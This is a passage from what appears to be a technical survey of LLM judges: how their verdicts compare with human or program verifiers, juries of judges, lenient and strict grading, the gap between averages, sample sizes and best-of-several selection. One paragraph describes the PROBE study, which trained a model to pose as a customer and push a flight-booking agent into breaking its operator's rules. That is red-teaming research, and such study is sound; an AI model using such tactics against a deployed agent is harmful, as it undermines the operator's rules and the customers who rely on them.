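| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 88.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 84.7% |

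Only two of the six judges improved when given a correct plan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got clearly worse. Verma and colleagues suggest that Gemini followed the plan too literally and marked down equally good alternatives, but their published examples show it giving full marks to faulty plans. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini's result was the same when they gave it a correct plan for an unrelated task instead, so it seems to have made little use of the plan's content.

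The program's grades aren't a perfect standard either, because the program penalises some plans that a person would accept. One annotator reviewed its grades for 120 hard plans. After Verma and colleagues corrected the grades based on that review, QwQ-32B dropped from first place to fourth and GPT-OSS-120B came first.

### Checking citations

Checking a citation resembles grading with a reference answer, because the judge compares a claim with the cited page. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested how capable a judge this task needs. They took a long report on 25 topics, put deliberate errors into about 60% of its claims, and had eight judges decide, for 624 claim-source pairs, whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table lists the judges by price.

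| Judge | Cost relative to the cheapest | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.461 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.343 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.463 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.322 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.551 | 0.701 |

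More expensive judges did no better on relevance. On support, the two most expensive judges did best, but Leung and colleagues say the eight can't be told apart because their confidence intervals overlap. Checking for overlap is a weak test here, since all eight graded the same pairs and comparing them pair by pair could detect smaller differences. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa is only 5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, at about 27 times the price.

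The two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, also had an advantage because they belonged to the panel of six models that proposed the reference labels, which a human reviewer then checked. On decisions where the panel disagreed, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on support.

All eight judges were too strict about relevance. They accepted 43% to 72% of the sources, while 79% are relevant according to the final labels. The prompt is probably part of the cause, because it asks whether the source provides supporting information, which belongs to the support criterion. A clearer prompt might therefore improve agreement more than a better model would. The judges were often too strict about support as well, rejecting 18% to 47% of the claims that their sources supported.

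The smallest judge with a published size in this study has 120B parameters, so the study can't show whether a really small one would be enough. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) suggests that it might. On 208 scientific claims, AttrScore-3B, a 3B model for checking attributions, separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o. The chance of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B and 0.87 for GPT-4o. A judge still needs a cut-off to turn its scores into verdicts. The share of citations judged unsupported in the same set of outputs varied by a factor of three to six, depending on which of five judges checked them.

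### Juries of several judges

A jury combines the verdicts of different judges, by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Like a panel of verifiers, it gains less when its members share mistakes. Three judges that are each 80% accurate would be right 89.6% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent. If all three instead misjudge the same tenth of the answers and their other errors are independent, the majority is right 86.9% of the time, and adding more judges that misjudge that same tenth could not raise its accuracy above 90%.

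The jury's members also need to be about equally accurate. If one judge has 90% accuracy and the other two have 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, even when all the errors are independent, so the best judge alone would be more accurate.

In *AgentJudgeBench*, a jury of all six judges was about as accurate as its best member. On hard tasks without the correct plan, the jury reached 79.5% and the best member, GPT-5.4, reached 79.8%. With the correct plan, the jury reached 82.5% and the best member, QwQ-32B, reached about 82.8%. The jury beat its average member by about 1 point without the correct plan and 1.6 points with it. A jury could therefore suit a team that has no verified sample for identifying the best judge, though the team would have to pay to run six judges instead of one.

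The gain was probably small because the judges made the same mistakes, as one would expect from the work of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. The judges were also all told to give full marks by default, which probably made their mistakes overlap more. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5 in the prompt without the correct plan, the judges came 4 to 6 points closer to the program on hard plans from the two weakest models, and at most 1 point closer on the others. In those two cases, changing the default helped more than adding five judges.

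A jury of only small judges might gain more from voting because weaker models' mistakes are less alike, but it would start from a lower accuracy.

Running one small judge several times is a poor substitute for a jury. When Jayarao and colleagues tried this with their Qwen3 judges, it tripled the computation and raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and took less computation than the repeated runs.

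Juries may be more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for settling them. In the study by Leung and colleagues, all six models on the panel agreed on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and the human reviewer confirmed those labels. The reviewer could see the panel's verdicts, which may have made them easier to confirm. On the 378 decisions that split the panel, even the best model matched the reviewer only 85% of the time on relevance and 67% on support. A team with a limited verification budget could accept the unanimous verdicts, checking only a small random sample, and send the split ones to the verifier.

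## The gap between a cheap judge's average and the verifier's

Sending doubtful verdicts to the verifier helps a team that acts on individual answers. A team that only reports its chatbot's average quality can tolerate many wrong verdicts, as long as the errors cancel out. The mean gap, the judge's policy mean minus the verifier's, measures the error that remains in the average.

### Deriving the gap from the error rates

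With yes/no verdicts, a policy mean is the share of answers that the grader accepts. Let p be the share that the verifier accepts, and let FPR and FNR be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge accepts a share p × (1 − FNR) of answers that the verifier also accepts, plus a share (1 − p) × FPR that the verifier rejects. Subtracting p from the total gives

mean gap = (1 − p) × FPR − p × FNR

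Here (1 − p) × FPR is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and p × FNR is the share that it wrongly rejects. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly accepted 120 of the 1,000 answers and wrongly rejected 20, so its gap was +0.10, or 10 percentage points. If it had wrongly rejected 120 instead of 20, its gap would have been zero, but its agreement rate would have fallen from 86% to 76%.

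For scores on a longer scale, the mean gap is the average signed error, so errors in opposite directions also cancel. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested rated the sentiment of sentences from 1 to 7. They were off by 0.37 points on a typical sentence, but their averages were only 0.07 points from the human average. TextBlob, a simple program that scores sentiment from word lists and rules, had a smaller gap of 0.02 points but made larger errors on single sentences. A team that chose its grader by the mean gap alone would have picked the worse tool. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Grok 4.3's scores for single answers were often far above or below the human experts' scores, but its average was only slightly higher than theirs.

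### One judge and two policies

The gap depends on p, so the same judge can have different gaps for different policies. Suppose a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.05 grades a weak policy and a strong one. The table shows the gap for each policy, and how the gaps change if a better judge cuts the false-positive rate to 0.10.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy | Difference |
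|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's mean | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Judge's mean, FPR 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.820 | 0.325 |
| Mean gap, FPR 0.30 | +0.195 | +0.020 | |
| Judge's mean, FPR 0.10 | 0.355 | 0.780 | 0.425 |
| Mean gap, FPR 0.10 | +0.055 | −0.020 | |

The weak policy has the larger gap because it produces more bad answers for the judge to accept. As p rises, the gap shrinks, reaches zero at p = FPR / (FPR + FNR), and then becomes negative. The zero point is p = 0.86 for the original judge and 0.67 for the better one. A team that checked the original judge only on the strong policy would find a gap of 2 points and might then trust the judge's average for the weak policy, which is almost 20 points too high.

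The factor 1 − FPR − FNR from the discussion of balanced accuracy is 0.65 for the original judge and 0.85 for the better one. Both values are positive but below 1, so both judges rank the policies correctly but understate the gap between them.

This shrinking can be severe. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback that models had written on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of it valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would overstate the share of valid feedback by about 7 points for GPT-4, the weakest of the six, and by roughly zero for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest. It would therefore report a difference of 1.9 points between them,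 when the true difference is 8.9.

### When unequal gaps reverse a ranking

A judge puts two policies in the wrong order when its gap for the worse policy exceeds its gap for the better one by more than the true difference between them. Apart from chance, this can't happen if the judge has the same false-positive and false-negative rates on both policies and those two rates add up to less than 1.

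Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of policy A's answers and 60% of policy B's. The judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good answers from both, but it wrongly accepts 10% of A's bad answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B sounds more confident when it is wrong. The judge's average score is then 69.5% for A and 73% for B, so B looks 3.5 points better when it is really 10 points worse.

Unequal gaps also explain why the Qwen2.5-72B judge ranked the two models in the wrong order in the study by Goel and colleagues. Its gap was 30 points for the smaller Qwen model and 16 for Llama, and this 14-point difference reversed Llama's 10-point lead.

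Recent benchmarks have found little sign that judges favour their own model family. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, tests for this by comparing two judges at a time. It takes the difference between their scores for one judge's own family and subtracts the difference between their scores for all other families, which removes the effect of one judge being stricter overall. The remainder was between −0.029 and +0.005 for the three pairs, less than the uncertainty in any single model's score. This test can't detect a preference that both judges share. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security breaches, judges from three companies also differed mainly in strictness, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. But the gap can still vary by family for other reasons. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) matched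 human scores more closely on work that people produced with Claude models than with GPT models.

If the gap is about the same for every policy, the judge and the verifier still rank the policies in the same order. The judge in *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) typically scored three models 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than people did, but ranked them in the same order. Two of the judges in *MA-Bench* disagreed on 16% of 131,985 verdicts, yet their means for 16 models had a rank correlation of 0.94.

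The scores are less stable than the rankings. *MirrorBench* (2026), which measures how closely models sound like humans when they play the user in a conversation, kept GPT-4o in that role and changed only the judge. On one measure, GPT-4o's score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and it was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge. Whatever the right score is, at least one of these judges must be off by at least 0.18.

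A judge that agrees closely with people on single answers can still show a false difference between two policies. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that statistical tests on uncorrected scores from such judges could report a difference between two systems far too often when there was none. For some measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when agreement was high. A possible reason is that a more consistent judge adds less noise, so even a small difference between its gaps for the two systems looks statistically significant.

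### Whether larger judges have smaller gaps

There is a simple argument that a larger judge must have a smaller gap. Larger judges disagree with the verifier less often, and the gap can't exceed the disagreement rate. It equals that rate only if all the errors go in the same direction.

Larger judges usually disagree less, but there are exceptions. Laddha and colleagues had small judges score article summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with human ones, counting 4 and above as good. The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 agreed with people on whether a summary was good 69% of the time, the 3B version 44% and the 7B version 64%. But the correlation with human scores rose with size, from 0.18 to 0.33 to 0.36. The 3B judge was better than the 1.5B judge at telling good summaries from bad ones, but its scores were probably too high or too low overall. Its mean squared error, which is the squared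 gap between the judge's average and the human average plus the variance of the errors, was more than three times as large as the 1.5B judge's.

The upper limit on the gap holds for all yes/no judges. For scores, the equivalent limit is the mean absolute error.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because only the limit has to shrink. Let L be the share of the judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call its leniency. Then

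mean gap = disagreement rate × (2L − 1)

A judge can disagree with the verifier on 20% of answers and still have the same average, if half of its errors are wrong acceptances and half are wrong rejections. If another judge disagrees on only 6% of answers but all of its errors are wrong acceptances, its average will be 6 points above the verifier's. Replacing the first judge with the second would improve almost every measure of accuracy on individual answers but make the average less accurate.

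Leniency can change a lot while accuracy stays about the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and prompt and model rarely affected it much. But leniency differed by up to 56 points between models, and detailed prompts lowered it by 29 points. For a judge with 96.5% accuracy, a 56-point change in leniency moves the mean gap by about 4 points. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because the judges' own votes decided the correct label wherever at least 90% of the judging set-ups agreed.

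A larger judge's errors might be more one-sided than a smaller one's. Some of a tiny judge's mistakes are close to random, and random mistakes partly cancel. A good judge's mistakes are more likely to have a common cause. The three best judges in the yes/no tests by Laddha and colleagues, with 8B to 14B parameters, disagreed with the exact checker on about 11% of answers. Of those errors, 60–65% were wrong acceptances, so the judges' averages were about 2 to 3 points above the checker's.

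### Seven judges against the same panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with their panel's majority vote on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, which allows a direct test of the gap. The published false positives, false negatives and agreement rate add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the false positives and false negatives are shares of all criteria. Subtracting the false negatives from the false positives therefore gives the judge's average minus the panel's, in percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues don't make this calculation. It counts every criterion equally, whereas their training reward gives some criteria more weight.

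| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Mean gap, medicine | Agreement, science | Mean gap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4 − 3.0 = +1.4 | 93.0% | 4.1 − 2.9 = +1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8 − 3.2 = +1.6 | 92.1% | 5.5 − 2.4 = +3.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7 − 1.4 = +6.3 | 90.4% | 8.4 − 1.2 = +7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5 | 90.8% | 5.7 − 3.5 = +2.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7 − 2.9 = +4.8 | 84.8% | 13.0 − 2.2 = +10.8 |
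| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3 − 6.8 = +3.5 | 75.8% | 19.8 − 4.4 = +15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1 − 1.0 = +36.1 | 67.5% | 31.0 − 1.5 = +29.5 |

The judges that agree most and least with the panel fit the argument that better agreement means a smaller gap. GPT-5 agrees most and has gaps of little more than a point, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agrees least and overstates the policy mean by 36.1 points in medicine and 29.5 in science.

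The judges in between don't fit this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B agrees with the panel less often than GPT-OSS-120B, but its gap is smaller in both subjects. In medicine, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the panel is 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, yet its gap is almost twice as large. Only 15% of GPT-5-mini's errors are wrong rejections, compared with 40% of GPT-4o-mini's, so they offset a much smaller share of its wrong acceptances.

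A judge's gap can also vary by subject. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement with the panel rises from 17% in medicine to 24% in science, but its gap more than quadruples, from 3.5 to 15.4 points. Assuming that the gap measured on medical questions also applies to science questions would therefore produce an error of about 12 points.

The smallest gaps in the table are weak evidence of which judge is best. The panel members' mean scores differ by about 5 points in medicine, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could disappear or change sign with a different verifier. All the figures come from one fairly weak policy. A stronger policy would leave fewer rejected criteria for a lenient judge to accept, which would probably reduce the largest gaps. Training the policy against one of these judges can also change the gap.

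### Evidence that judges are lenient

All 14 gaps in the table are positive, and most other studies that compare judges with experts also find that judges score answers too high. An obvious explanation is that a judge deducts marks only for the faults it detects, so any it misses leave the score too high.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found large gaps between LLM judges' and human experts' scores on university-level mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 people with PhD-level training graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, with a pass being a score of at least 0.9, while the experts passed 67.7%, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick inflated the mean score by up to 0.36, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20 and Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 0.18. Claude Opus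 4.5 was a frontier model, so using a more capable judge doesn't necessarily remove the gap.

Judges are lenient in other professional fields as well. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored merchant risk assessments an average of 0.46 points higher than the consensus of 26 payments industry experts. Four of the five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* were more lenient than human experts. Most criteria in that rubric describe faults, so a lenient judge understates how many errors a policy makes.

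Giving the judge the right answer doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' answers to a Polish legal examination, with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt. It still scored every answer higher than the examining committee. The two gave similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee identified.

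It is less clear whether smaller judges are more lenient. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both have larger positive gaps than GPT-5 in the table, but GPT-OSS-20B has smaller ones than GPT-OSS-120B. *Taming Scylla* (2026), which tests coding agents, used three Claude models as judges. Haiku 4.5, the smallest tier, gave the most generous scores, and Opus 4.5, the largest, the most conservative. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single case study with scores between 0.90 and 1. The study also had no verifier, so we can't tell which judge was closest to the truth.

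A lenient judge can also have a small gap if the policy rarely makes mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback would have a gap of about +2 points on that data, but +35.5 points for a policy that is right half the time. A majority vote among all 14 judges was still lenient, catching only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

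Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the formula, its gap at the same share of invalid feedback would be about −11.5 points, which would make its average one of the worst. The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate, although Jain and colleagues emphasise that judges overestimate quality. That judge put the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, when the experts had found 92.8%.

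### Judges that are too strict

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, nearly all of the judge's errors were wrong rejections. The judge and human raters gave the same verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so its mean was 62.1%, 9.9 points below the human mean of 72.0%. That is close to the largest possible gap, which would have been 11.7 points if every disagreement had been a wrong rejection. One cause is that the judge sometimes rejected correct answers that lacked detail, while the human raters accepted them.

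A strict judge's average can still be close to the verifier's. In *SecRespond*, the judges were slightly stricter than a security expert, but their scores differed from the expert's by only 0.15 points on average, so the gap between the averages was at most 0.15 points.

The most extreme case is in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break its operator's rules. During training, an LLM judge helped decide whether the agent had broken four of the 20 rules, such as the rule to mention premium options when available. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 of these cases by hand and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge's decisions with their labels on the other 207.

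| | People: no violation | People: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: no violation | 44 | 4 | 48 |
| Judge: violation | 121 | 38 | 159 |
| Total | 165 | 42 | 207 |

The judge reported a violation in 77% of cases, and people did so in 20%. If "no violation" counts as a pass, the judge's pass rate was 23%, about 57 points below the human rate of 80%. The judge agreed with people on only 39.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.084, which is close to chance. It was fairly consistent with itself, though, and gave the same label more than 90% of the time when Mishra and colleagues reran it on 50 conversations.

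The judge seems to have ignored the conditions under which the rules applied. For example, one rule required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The judge's reports that the agent had broken this rule were all wrong, and the agent hardly ever tried to make, change or cancel a booking.

Despite this gap, the study's methods for finding violations ranked in the same order when Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with fixed programmatic checks. The share of the 20 rules that the best trained models got the agent to break fell from 60% to 55%. This measure counts a rule as broken if the agent breaks it at least once in 50 conversations, so extra false alarms about a rule the agent did break don't change the result. The judge's errors affected counts of violations far more.

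An untested judge is therefore more likely to be lenient than harsh, but the direction of the gap depends on the task, the prompt and the judge. A team needs a sample of verified answers to find out the direction in its own case.

### How precisely a sample measures the gap

The judge and the verifier grade the same answers, so the margin of error should come from the differences between their verdicts. For each answer, the difference is +1 if the judge wrongly accepts it, −1 if the judge wrongly rejects it and 0 if the two agree. The mean gap is the average of these differences. With n independently sampled answers, its standard error is

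standard error = √[(disagreement rate − gap²) / n]

Suppose a team verifies 400 answers and finds that the judge wrongly accepted 10% of them and wrongly rejected 5%. The gap is 0.05, the disagreement rate is 0.15, and the standard error is √(0.1475 / 400) = 0.019. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, so the gap is 0.05 ± 0.038. The judge is probably too lenient, but its gap could be between 1 and 9 percentage points.

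A common mistake is to calculate the margin as if the judge and the verifier had graded separate sets of answers. If the verifier accepted 70% of the answers in this example and the judge 75%, that method would give a margin of ±0.062, and the team would wrongly conclude that the gap might be zero.

The 250 verified answers in the opening example would give a margin of ±0.048 at the same error rates. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 5,700 verified answers, or more than $28,000 at $5 per human judgment.

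The less often a judge disagrees with the verifier, the fewer verified answers are needed to measure the gap between their averages to a given precision. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of the 400 answers and wrongly rejected 1%, the margin would be only ±0.017. So a larger judge usually needs fewer verified answers, although it doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap.

Calculating the margin of error takes more care with rubrics, because a judge's errors on different criteria for the same answer are likely to be related. The rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues have about 26 criteria per prompt, so 1,000 prompts give about 26,000 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the margin on GPT-OSS-20B's gap in medicine would be about 0.4 points. If the errors on each answer always occurred together, it would be 1.9 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two, so GPT-OSS-20B's lead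 of 1.1 points over GPT-OSS-120B may be due to chance. The safe method is to calculate the difference between the judge's and the verifier's total scores for each answer, and use the number of answers as the sample size.

Comparing two policies takes even more data, because the ranking depends on the difference between their gaps. With 400 separately sampled answers from each policy and the same error rates as before, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points. A sample of that size could miss a difference in gaps large enough to reverse the order of two policies 3 points apart.

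## Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt

When a judge selects the best of several answers to one prompt, only the order in which it ranks them matters. A judge can agree closely with the verifier over a whole dataset and still misrank the answers to a single prompt, because much of that agreement may be about which prompts get good answers.

### Prompt averages and deviations

Each score can be split into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

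J(x, a) = J̄(x) + j(x, a)

V(x, a) = V̄(x) + v(x, a)

Here J̄(x) is the judge's average score for the answers to prompt x, and j(x, a) is how far answer a's score is above or below that average. The verifier's scores split the same way. Because J̄(x) is the same for every answer to x, which answer scores highest depends only on j(x, a).

The overall correlation, calculated over all answers to all prompts, depends on both parts:

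overall correlation = [Cov(J̄, V̄) + Cov(j, v)] / (SD of J × SD of V)

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between j and v alone.

Landesberg gives the example of four answers whose true scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected score is 0.74 instead of 0.90. If there is also a harder prompt, where the true scores and the judge's tied scores are all 0.50 lower, the choice is still random on both prompts, but the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores across all eight answers is 0.94.

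Something similar happens with real data. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 automatic scorers of English-to-German translations with human ratings. One scorer reads only the English source, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. Its within-text correlation is zero, but its overall correlation is 0.262, which puts it 13th, ahead of the widely used BLEU score (0.149). It has presumably learned which texts are hard to translate. Translation researchers have long separated the two kinds of correlation. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the field's annual comparison of scorers traditionally grouped scores by source text.

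### Best of four on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg tested selection on the Chatbot Arena prompts and answers from *Causal Judge Evaluation*. Each prompt had four answers, one from each policy except the deliberately bad one. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, the highest score won, and ties were broken at random. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

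recovery = (average of judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average of best picks − average of random picks)

All three averages use the verifier's scores. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best answer.

The judge's overall correlation with the verifier was 0.47, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.27 and its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four. In 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, both got the same score.

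Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the verifier's. The formula above then implies that agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The overall correlation would still be about 0.41 if the judge's and verifier's scores were uncorrelated among answers to the same prompt.

Within-prompt correlation predicts recovery fairly well. If scores are normally distributed within each prompt and never tie, the two are equal. For example, with a correlation of 0.27, an answer that the judge scores two standard deviations above the prompt average is on average 0.54 standard deviations above it by the verifier's scores, so the judge's pick keeps 27% of the possible gain. The actual recovery was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties.

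Adding obviously bad answers makes the judge look much better. When Landesberg included the deliberately bad policy, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

### Other judges

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, and compared two cheap judges with GPT-5.2 as the verifier.

| Judge | Verifier | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
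|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Stored scores | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stored scores | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Stored scores | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stored scores | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stored scores | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |

GPT-5-mini's picks achieve only about half of the possible gain, even though its overall correlation of 0.84 would satisfy most teams. GPT-4.1-nano's picks recover 2% of the gain, which is hardly better than random. That is surprisingly low, since Gemini 2.5 Flash recovers 24% with a slightly lower within-prompt correlation. Landesberg doesn't report how many prompts this comparison used, so the difference could be due to chance.

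These two judges show that a cheap judge can be worse at choosing the best answer than its overall correlation suggests. They can't show how selection changes with size, because OpenAI publishes neither model's parameter count and the models differ in generation as well as price. GPT-5-mini is 7 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1-nano is 35 times cheaper.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because a rule that preserves their order changes the judge's choices only where it creates or breaks ties. When Landesberg fitted such a rule to the five judges, their overall correlations rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

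### Which model was the judge?

The main test uses the stored GPT-5 scores that Landesberg and Narayan collected as its verifier, so it doesn't measure whether the judge picks the answers people would prefer.

Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge, which is hard to reconcile with the results. GPT-5 is unlikely to correlate at only 0.47 with its own scores, and in a separate test on 40 prompts it recovered 79.8%. The main judge may have been GPT-4.1-nano, which supplied the dataset's cheap scores and has almost the same correlations with GPT-5.2 as the main judge. Landesberg also reports running the judge at temperature zero, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan used for GPT-4.1-nano but say was unavailable for GPT-5. If this is right, the 21% was measured on a small, cheap judge and is weak evidence about strong ones.

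### Several answers from one policy

The four answers in the main test came from different policies, but a chatbot that drafts several answers would normally use one policy for all of them. Landesberg tested this case with four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the verifier. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher.

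*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence and compares judges of different sizes. Ten specialised judges chose among ten answers from the same model on maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. One answer was the model's default, produced at temperature zero, and the other nine were random samples. In the table, 0 means the judge's picks were as good as the default answers, and 1 means they were the best available. Random picks scored −0.193.

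| Judge family | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.171 |
| Skywork-Critic | 0.039 | | 0.177 |

The 8B judges barely improved on the default answer, while the 70B judges achieved about 17% of the possible improvement. When the baseline is a random choice instead, as in Landesberg's test, the 8B judges achieved roughly 19% and the 70B judges roughly 31%.

On RewardBench, the two Skywork judges differ by only 4 points in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Answers from a single model look more alike, so the judge has to assess their content. A team that chose the 8B judge because of its RewardBench score would therefore lose most of the benefit of selection.

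The benefit of a larger judge also depended on the task. In maths, judges helped more when they were larger relative to the model that wrote the answers, and judges about a tenth of that model's size gave worse results than the default. In coding, the judge's relative size made no difference, and most judges did worse than the default. On two maths benchmarks, no judge reliably beat choosing the most common final answer without a judge.

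### Comparing answers in pairs

If ties are part of the problem, asking the judge which of two answers is better might help. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, grading each pair both ways.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the verifier when neither called a tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

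Most of the gain came from pairs of answers that had tied when scored separately. When the verifier preferred one answer in a tied pair, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

Both recovery figures are too high for typical answers, because 500 of the pairs were controls pairing a normal answer with a deliberately bad one. The controls can't explain most of the improvement, though. If both methods got every control right, the controls would account for at most 21 percentage points of either figure, and direct comparison would still recover at least 51% on the other pairs. The judge's identity is a bigger concern, because if the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, much of the improvement would come from the better model.

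The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they give no reason to expect direct comparison will always help.

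Other studies mostly favour comparing answers in pairs over rating each one separately. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, comparison usually beat separate ratings, which were often so lenient that several answers tied for the top score. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments instead of 10. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons with a tournament that concentrates on answers with similar results so far. For 16 answers, it needs 16 to 48 comparisons instead of 120. On code and maths problems, where models judged their own answers, the tournament raised the share solved by up to 10% compared with separate scores.

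In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference on 500 pairs of solutions, where comparing the two solutions was 86% accurate and scoring them separately was 59% accurate. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each of 192 problems and compare each program with four others. With an exact checker as the verifier, a random program was correct 61% of the time and the top-ranked one 72%, while 83% of the problems had at least one correct program. Choosing the top-ranked program therefore recovered 50% of the possible gain over a random choice, and about 31% on the hardest third of the problems. The full method, which also rewrites the programs, seemed to help on questions with checkable answers but made results worse in subjective fields.

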